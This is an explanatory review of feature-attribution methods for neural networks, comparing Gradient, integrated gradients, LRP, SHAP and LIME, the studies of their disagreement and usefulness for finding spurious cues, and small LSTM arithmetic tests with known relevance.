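# Choosing an explanation method for neural networks, and the need for more tests of relevance

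## What explanation methods do, and why their answers are hard to check

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and a single input, and scores each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a table column, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers built many of these methods for neural networks. A network is a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights set by training on labelled examples. Reading the weights does not reveal why one scan was classified as diseased and another as healthy. A doctor who could see which region of the scan drove the result could better judge whether to accept it. An engineer could use the same scores to discover that a network relies on something it should not.

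Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, refers to dozens of methods from the last decade. Different methods often give different scores for the same decision, and on ordinary data nobody knows the correct scores to check them against.

### One decision and its relevance scores

Suppose a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative receives the two-word review "Not good". The network turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding), passes these through its layers, and produces one score per class. It chooses the class with the higher score, which here is negative. An explanation method then gives each word a relevance score for a chosen class. The score is above zero if the word counted for the class, below zero if it counted against it, and near zero if it hardly mattered.

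Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, computed such scores on a real sentiment classifier. Across 213 two-word phrases that pair a negation with a positive word and that the network had classified as negative, the average score towards the negative class was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. These signs seem sensible because in "not good", "not" makes the phrase negative and "good" pulls the other way. But a different method could reasonably give "good" a different sign, as the definitions below make clear.

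### How the common methods compute relevance

We write $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the network's score for the chosen class, $x_i$ for one number in the input, and $R_i$ for that number's relevance. For most methods, a word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the numbers in its embedding.

The simplest method, usually called Gradient, takes the slope of the output with respect to each input and squares it:

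$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x})\right)^2$$

It measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in $x_i$. Squaring throws away the sign, so Gradient cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gradient×Input keeps the sign and multiplies the slope by the value of the input:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x})\cdot x_i$$

In a linear model this is weight times value, which is exactly what the input added to the sum. Networks are not linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example where slopes fail. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give $x$ no relevance, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

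Integrated gradients addresses this problem by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $\mathbf{x}'$ to the actual input. The baseline, such as a black image or all-zero embeddings for text, represents the absence of information.

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so $x$ gets $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in output. The scores always sum to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called completeness. However, they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients give each input a score of one half with baseline (0, 0), but with baseline (1, 0) the first input gets 0 and the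 second gets 1, even though the model and its output are the same.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no path. It starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, each neuron dividing its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a neuron $j$ that computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $a_i$ are the incoming values, $w_{ij}$ the weights and $b_j$ a constant (the bias), the common epsilon rule reads:

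$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The rule aims to conserve relevance, so that all the relevance entering a layer from above passes to the layer below and the input scores sum to $f(\mathbf{x})$. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electric charge and describe two ways relevance is lost. The first is through a neuron's bias. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose bias is 1, so that $z_j = 3$. If the neuron's relevance is 3, the inputs receive 3 and −1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias and is not passed down. The second is through the small number $\epsilon$, which keeps the denominator away from zero when contributions nearly cancel but also absorbs a little relevance.

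LRP is a family of rules. The rule above covers weighted sums, but an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory, also multiplies signals by "gates" with values between 0 and 1. The LRP-all variant assigns all the relevance to the signal, on the reasoning that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. Other variants split the relevance between gate and signal proportionally, by absolute size, or in half, so a result about one variant may not hold for another. In some networks, two methods with different names give the same result. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that LRP without the stabilizer $\epsilon$ equals Gradient×Input when the only nonlinearities are ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several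 values). If the flat function above is read as such a network, LRP assigns all the relevance to the output neuron's bias and none to $x$, even though relevance is conserved.

The remaining methods treat the network as a box and change what goes in. Occlusion sets a word's embedding to zero and records how far the output falls:

$$R_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{|x_i=0})$$

Suppose a classifier's score for "negative" is 3 for "not good", 1 for "not" alone, −2 for "good" alone, and 0 when both words are blank. Occlusion then gives "not" a relevance of $3-(-2)=5$ and "good" a relevance of $3-1=2$. So "good" counts *towards* the negative class, because removing it lowers the score from 3 to 1. The two relevance scores also sum to 7, while the output is 3, because occlusion credits each word with the effect of the pair.

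SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, shares out that joint effect. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ input parts and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. If the parts are added one at a time, a part's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. With the invented numbers, "not" adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so it gets 3. "Good" adds −2 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets 0. The scores now sum to the output, but "good" has a relevance of zero because its two effects cancel, even though the decision clearly depends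 on it.

Exact computation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so practical versions use a sample of subsets. Users must also decide how to represent an absent word. They can replace it with a baseline, average over replacements from other data, or average only over replacements that fit the remaining words. These choices give different scores when the parts of an input are correlated.

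LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asks for a simple model that imitates the network near one input:

$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The procedure draws many variants $z$ of the text with words randomly left out and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs, using as input $z'$, which records only which words are present. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes variants closer to the original count more, and $\Omega(g)$ limits how many words the explanation may use. The fitted weights are the relevance scores. Because a linear model has one weight per word, it cannot represent how "not" changes the meaning of "good". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

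Another weakness of occlusion, SHAP and LIME is that they run the network on sentences with missing words. These inputs are often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to them may have little to do with how it handled the full sentence.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect the model to use. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example where the two differ. It comes from the 20 newsgroups corpus, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups that researchers use to train topic classifiers. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in posts to the electronics group, so a network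 trained on this data is likely to treat the name as a sign of electronics. When Poerner and colleagues applied LRP to a post by Joel Kolstad, the method marked the surname as relevant, but the human annotator had not listed it among the words that bear on the topic.

LRP's answer here counts as a mistake if the annotator is the standard, but it probably matches what the network learned. The count of 11 in 13 is only indirect evidence of this, since it describes the corpus, but it is hard to see why a network would not use such a convenient cue.

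Ribeiro and colleagues found the same kind of cue in the same corpus. Their classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. Without the headers, the classifier used the names of prolific posters. An explanation that highlighted only religious vocabulary would have looked better to most readers but hidden the defect. Explanations used to decide whether to trust a classifier therefore shouldn't be judged by how well they match human expectations.

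### When a relevance map looks wrong

Suppose nobody had counted how often the name Kolstad occurs, and an engineer sees it highlighted as evidence for electronics. The network may have learned a silly cue, which the method correctly shows, or it may have classified the post by its content, and the method has assigned the relevance to the wrong word. The map looks the same in both cases. A map that highlights only technical terms is no more reliable, because a method that tends to highlight rare or striking words would produce it whatever the network did.

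Arras and colleagues point out that real data typically has no ground-truth relevance (the relevance an input part ought to receive), and that a strange map can come from a bad explanation method or from a classifier error. For their averages on negated phrases, they selected examples by the class the network had predicted, to keep out classifier errors as far as possible. This doesn't address the possibility that the explanation method is bad. They also examined a misclassified sentence, "it never fails to engage us", in which the relevance scores suggested that the network had ignored "never". This diagnosis may well be correct, but it relies on the same kind of scores that need checking.

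Sundararajan and colleagues had described the same problem two years earlier, and they add that the test itself may be at fault. One popular test alters the pixels with the highest relevance and measures how far the output drops. But the output may drop only because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much relevance falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object. But the object's surroundings can also matter. For a picture of a butterfly, their own method also highlighted the leaf it sat on. They report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the explanation method, and side effects of altering the data.

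Sundararajan and colleagues therefore turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have, such as completeness. *The Explanation Game (2019)* likewise links the popularity of axiomatic arguments to the difficulty of evaluating relevance scores by experiment. Axioms rule out some methods but don't determine which scores are right, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

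Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every method makes assumptions and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method's baseline and other choices define the question it answers. This argument is persuasive when the function being explained is the product of two inputs or the smaller of the two, but it does not justify giving high relevance to a word the network ignores. Detecting that error requires knowing which words the network ignores.

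### The first calls for tests with known relevance

Kindermans and colleagues arrived at this need by studying noise. They found that no existing method explicitly accounted for inputs that mix the signal of interest with distracting variation. In their model, the data are the sum of the two, and a linear detector must respond to the signal while cancelling the distraction. For example, one input might be signal plus noise, and a second the same noise alone. The detector recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Gradient therefore scores the two inputs equally, although the second contains no signal. Whether this is an error depends on what one wants to know, since the detector needs the second input to cancel the noise.

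They then added increasing noise to images of handwritten digits. The maps from LRP without a stabilizer were crisp on clean images and got worse as the noise increased, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. They judged all of this by eye. In their conclusion, they call for benchmark tasks in which the relevant component is known.

Poerner and colleagues saw no comprehensive evaluation of explanation methods in language processing. They objected to using human annotation as the standard because it is expensive, limited in size and subject, and focused on what people attend to. They also objected to deletion tests, which remove words in order of relevance and track the classifier's accuracy, because these give the network ungrammatical sentences. They wanted grammatical texts in which the location of the evidence is known from how the text was produced.

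Arras and colleagues found that researchers had never compared some methods for recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, with one another, and had checked one of them only by looking at its maps. To their knowledge, nobody had tried any such method on a toy problem with a known relevance value. The closest precedent, according to their chapter on LSTMs, treated relevance as yes-or-no, which tests whether a method finds the relevant inputs but not whether it assigns them the right amount of relevance. They proposed adding and subtracting two numbers as a test. A network can learn this task almost without error, so a badly wrong relevance score is much harder to attribute to the network's own errors.

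## How much methods disagree about the same decision, and what that does to trust

Suppose a lender's model takes a weighted sum of four facts about an applicant and refuses the loan if the total is above 3. The table gives the weights, the applicant's values and the relevance scores from two common methods. The numbers are invented, and the model is simple enough that both sets of scores are easy to check by hand.

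| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Gradient×Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments (% of income) | 40 | 35 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Default rate in home district (%) | 12 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The applicant's total is 3.6, so the lender refuses. Gradient×Input, which here is weight times value, ranks debt as the main reason. If the average applicant stands in for absent features, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from the average, and ranks the home district first and debt last. The attribution for two years in the job also changes sign, because two years lower the total compared with zero years but raise it compared with the average of six.

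The applicant's next step depends on which explanation the lender sends. If the letter cites her debt, she will probably try to pay it down. She would get the loan once her payments fell to 28% of her income, but not at the average of 35%, where her total would still be 3.35. If it cites her district, she may conclude that only moving house would help, and give up on a loan she could have got.

An auditor who reads the Gradient×Input scores would see an ordinary refusal over debt. The SHAP scores would lead her to ask whether the lender disadvantages people from poor districts, and whether district is a proxy for ethnicity. She could then rerun the application with an average district, find that the total drops to 2.8, and report that the applicant's address decided the case. She could run the same check on a neural network, but only if she had a reason to suspect the district.

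A developer faces the same choice. If she believes debt is the problem, she will check how the system calculates debt and leave the district in the model. If she believes the district is the problem, she will remove that feature and retrain the model.

### How practitioners define disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such conflicts arise with real models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

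Nearly all of them (24) thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly, so they did not mind if one method gave a feature a score of 2.0 and another gave it 0.25. They were concerned when the methods differed on which features were most important, what order they came in, or whether their signs were positive or negative. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, although the model and its prediction were the same.

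Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only the top *k* features of each explanation, meaning the *k* with the largest scores regardless of sign. The last two use any set of features the user cares about. The right-hand column shows their values for the loan, with *k* = 3 for the first four and all four features for the last two.

| Measure | What it calculates | Loan case |
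|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* that appears in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with both the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order) | −0.4 |
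| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 1/3 |

### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples subsets), Gradient, Gradient×Input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two models built from decision trees on each of two tables of personal data. COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features for each and a risk tool's rating of how likely they are to reoffend. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, with twenty features for each. They also compared explanations of an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic and of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

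On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Too little sampling is unlikely to be the cause. Seven features have only 128 subsets, so KernelSHAP could use them all and compute exact Shapley values. For the other sampling methods, the researchers added samples until the scores settled.

Feature agreement looked better on COMPAS, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because Krishna and colleagues set *k* to 5 and the dataset has only seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and two methods that picked their five at random would agree on 71% of them on average.

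The news classifier was a harder test because each sentence has dozens of words. Among the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This may overstate the disagreement. If one method's list is the other's with a new word inserted at the top, the lists share ten of their eleven words but have zero rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues also tried measures that give credit for nearby positions, and these showed slightly less disagreement. Gradient and Gradient×Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected for random lists.

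For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 12 of whom they had already interviewed, five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. They had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the study shows how people handle conflicts but doesn't measure how common conflicts are. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option, and Gradient×Input only 7.0%.

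About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, with newer papers preferred. Another 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, often without further argument. In 32% of cases, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better. That is a judgment of plausibility, and it has the same weakness that the "Posting" header revealed in the newsgroup classifier example.

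Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, such as ease of implementation or a favourite method. Five had no clear way to decide, and two would use a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know what to do, but that is 12 of these 14 people, so it is weak evidence. Katakam (2026), who works at the credit company Credit Karma, remarks in *AGOP-IxG* that people choose SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients by convention. He is promoting his own method, but his remark fits the interviews well.

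The two people who would measure faithfulness have the most promising idea, but they would then have to choose a measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many and that users are still unsure how to proceed. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

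### Whether explanations help people find a model's faults

Disagreement would matter less if explanations still helped people catch bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to catch one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations still help when nobody knows what fault to look for.

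They used planted shortcuts, artificial cues added to the training data so that the network learns to rely on them. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. Their other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and they also used knee X-rays and photos of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

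The researchers then compared relevance maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue. Their similarity index is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. For bone age networks that relied on the tag, similarity ranged from 0.65 for Gradient to 0.81 for Guided Backprop, a variant of Gradient. So the maps showed a visible cue to someone who already knew about it. But for networks that ignored the tag, similarity to the same ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who relied on these maps could easily reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

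An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only have X-rays without it. To test this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean images, and concluded that the methods do not reveal the fault. Their results only partly support this, because the maps did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity on bone age was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. However, two networks trained separately may produce different maps without either being faulty, and a map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight.

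Their experiment with 200 people is more direct. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. They tested SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a class. Influence functions find the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

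| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a 3, meaning they were undecided, while those without explanations gave it a 4. No uninformed group clearly rejected the model. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV did, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance. Relevance maps seem more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using them this way, on images that contain the suspected cue and for the class associated with that cue.

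They also cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which relevance maps helped people no more than similar training images did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations differ reliably between sound and faulty models, the difference helps an engineer only if she notices it.

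### What the law asks for

European law gives people like the loan applicant a claim to an explanation but does not specify which method should produce it. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions with serious effects that rest on high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' credit, and provides for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Neither article names an explanation method, a baseline input or a test for the explanation to pass. The lender could argue that either debt or the district was a main element of the refusal, and support either claim with a widely used method.

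A lender could also pick the method that suits it. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found that methods also disagree strongly when they explain a decision by stating which change to the input would have reversed it. A malicious user with several such explanations to choose from can include or exclude a particular feature. A lender could use this to avoid mentioning districts without writing anything false.

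### Disagreement is not always error

Both explanations of the loan refusal are correct. Gradient×Input shows what each feature added to the total compared with zero, and SHAP shows what it added compared with the average applicant. Gradient would give a third main reason, missed payments, because one more missed payment raises the total by 0.6, more than a one-unit increase in any other feature would. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two methods is correct is ill-posed in cases like this. A no-free-lunch theorem from 2022 also shows that no single method can approximate a model best over every range of inputs.

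The measurements by Krishna and colleagues partly support this reply. On the tabular data, Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but disagreement between the two pairs was consistently stronger. One would expect this pattern if the disagreement reflects a difference in what is measured, since Gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the other two measure how much each feature contributed. The methods also disagreed on logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve and leaves little room for error in an explanation.

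Krishna and colleagues also suggest that methods may disagree because complex models lead to explanations that are false in different ways. The methods they tested disagreed about as much on the neural network as on logistic regression, or more. Their data cannot separate this cause from the other, because nobody knew the correct scores for the neural network.

Even if every method correctly measures what it is meant to, the reader has to know what that is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction. For the loan, the first concerns whether people with high debt default more often, and the second whether this applicant's debt counted against her in the model's decision. An applicant who reads "main reason: debt" cannot tell which of these the lender means, or whether her debt was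 compared with zero debt or average debt.

### Why agreement is no test of correctness

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one is wrong, but some researchers have treated agreement as evidence that an explanation is correct. They did so when studying attention, a mechanism that assigns each word a weight and uses these weights to combine information from the whole text. The weights look like relevance scores, and many papers displayed them as such. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should rank words much as established methods do. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with Gradient×Input and with a method that leaves out one word at a time. In later papers, researchers treated a higher correlation as a sign that they had made attention more faithful.

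Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether the established methods agree. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which scores inputs by how activations differ from those on a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP. Of these two, Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. They applied the methods to an LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer (a network built mainly from attention layers), on two sets of film reviews and three sets of sentence pairs. For each data set they trained three copies of each network and explained 500 examples per copy.

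Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the loan, two of the six pairs of features are in the same order and four are not, so $\tau = (2-4)/6 \approx -0.33$.

On DistilBERT, attention had a $\tau$ between 0.05 and 0.27 with the other methods, so it fails by Jain and Wallace's standard. But LIME and DeepLIFT reached only 0.003 to 0.15 with each other, so each would also fail if judged against the other. Agreement was much higher on the LSTM for film reviews, where integrated gradients and DeepLIFT reached 0.73 and 0.87, but it fell to between 0.25 and 0.50 for sentence pairs. A researcher's verdict on attention would therefore depend on the method it was compared with, the network and the task.

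Both versions of SHAP approximate Shapley values, so their disagreement is the hardest to explain by saying that methods answer different questions. For short film reviews, the $\tau$ between them was 0.81 on the LSTM but 0.04 on DistilBERT. Different reference inputs may explain some of this gap, and so may the use of $\tau$, which gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. In one review, almost all methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. Still, it is hard to believe that both approximations work well on DistilBERT.

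Methods can agree closely for reasons other than being correct. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP reached an agreement of 0.97 on the LSTM for short film reviews, which is unsurprising because Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients. Two methods can also make the same mistake, as when Gradient and Gradient×Input both wrongly give no relevance to the input of the function that rises and then flattens.

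Engineers can also increase agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between methods as something to control while training the model. This may help a team that wants consistent explanations, but agreement produced by training isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right. Katakam calls the approach circular because it rewards methods for agreeing with each other rather than for finding what drives the output.

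Neely and colleagues also object that using agreement as a test assumes there is one ideal ranking. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which should come first, and several rankings may be equally faithful. They advise practitioners to try various methods and have people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. This is a weak test of faithfulness, for the same reason that intuition was a poor guide for the COMPAS participants. They have a better plan for future work, which is to construct toy data in which each input has a single correct ranking, or at least a single correct set of top words, and see whether the methods recover it.

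## Arithmetic tests on a network with one memory cell

Arras and colleagues tested explanation methods against known answers by training very small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, then checking whether the relevance scores matched those numbers. They report results for seven methods, counting each variant of LRP separately. Four passed the addition test, but only two of these also passed the subtraction test.

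### One cell and its gates

At each step of a sequence, an LSTM cell computes a signal from the current input and its own previous output. The signal is a weighted sum of these values, which the tanh function squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. The cell computes its gates from the same values, with other weights and a different function. The memory then changes as follows:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,s_t$$

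The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the signal $s_t$ enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays. If both gates are 1, the cell adds up the signals. An output gate controls how much the cell passes on.

Arras and colleagues used a single cell. The signal and the three gates each have two input weights, one weight for the previous output and one bias, for a total of 16 parameters. One more weight turns the cell's final output into the answer, so the whole network has 17.

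### The numbers to add or subtract

Every step of the sequence is a pair of numbers, one of which is zero. The two numbers that count are in the top row, and all the others are in the bottom row. Here is an invented sequence of six steps, with the relevance that each step should receive:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (use) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom row (ignore) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
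| Expected relevance, addition | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected relevance, subtraction | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The correct output is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. The task is a variant of the adding problem, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used in 1996 to test whether a network can remember information over many steps. Their version used markers to identify the two numbers. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

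For addition, the numbers had absolute values between 0.5 and 1 and could be positive or negative. For subtraction, they were all positive. The researchers trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Only about half of the addition networks and a third of the subtraction networks learned the task well. For each task, the researchers used 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The typical error of these networks was less than 0.01, which is far too small to explain a badly wrong relevance score.

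Addition and subtraction are still used to test explanation methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods on both, among other tasks, but uses a Llama language model instead of a single memory cell.

### How to score an explanation

Call the two numbers $n_a$ and $n_b$, their relevance scores $R_a$ and $R_b$, and the network's output $y$. Arras and colleagues computed three things over the test sequences:

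- the correlation of $R_a$ with $n_a$, and of $R_b$ with $n_b$. Both should be 100% for addition. For subtraction, the second should be −100%.
- the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that falls on the two positions: the average of $(|R_a|+|R_b|)/\sum_t |R_t|$. It should be 100%.
- the squared gap between the summed relevance and the output: the average of $(R_a+R_b-y)^2$. It should be zero.

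No single measure is enough. Suppose a method scores the six steps of the subtraction example 0.15, 0.5, −0.15, 0, −0.2 and 0. The relevance of the two numbers sums to 0.3, so the squared gap is zero, but both scores are wrong and 30% of the relevance is on steps that don't matter. Correlation doesn't detect errors of scale, so a method that halved every score would still reach 100%.

The correlations do have the advantage of not depending on the baseline, which strongly affected the loan explanations. Measuring each number from the average of 0.75 instead of from zero would shift all of a method's scores by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged.

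### Four rules for relevance at a gate

The variants of LRP differ in how they divide relevance where a gate multiplies a signal. Let $g$ be the gate's value, $s$ the signal's value, and $R$ the relevance of their product. The last two columns of the table show how each rule divides $R$ when $g = 0.9$, $s = -0.6$ and $R = -0.54$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate, example | Signal, example |
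|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | −0.54 |
| LRP-prop | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | −1.62 | 1.08 |
| LRP-abs | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | −0.324 | −0.216 |
| LRP-half | $0.5R$ | $0.5R$ | −0.27 | −0.27 |

All four rules conserve relevance, but LRP-prop distributes it oddly here. Because the gate and the signal have opposite signs, the denominator is only 0.3. The gate receives three times the relevance of the product, and the signal's relevance changes from negative to positive.

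Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed LRP-all in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They reasoned that giving the gate a share of the relevance is unnecessary because the gate already scales the product in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layer above.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, worked this out for a single cell that forgets nothing. They wanted to spread a reward that arrives late over the earlier actions that earned it. If the gate acts as a weight on the signal, the relevance of the signal at step $t$ is

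$$R_t = \frac{i_t s_t}{\sum_{\tau} i_\tau s_\tau}\,R_{\text{output}}$$

This is each step's share of the final memory. If the network stores 0.9 and −0.6 and outputs 0.3, the formula gives $\frac{0.9}{0.3}\times 0.3 = 0.9$ for the first number and −0.6 for the second, which are the correct values. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derived the formula for positive values only, because LRP has problems when positive and negative contributions cancel.

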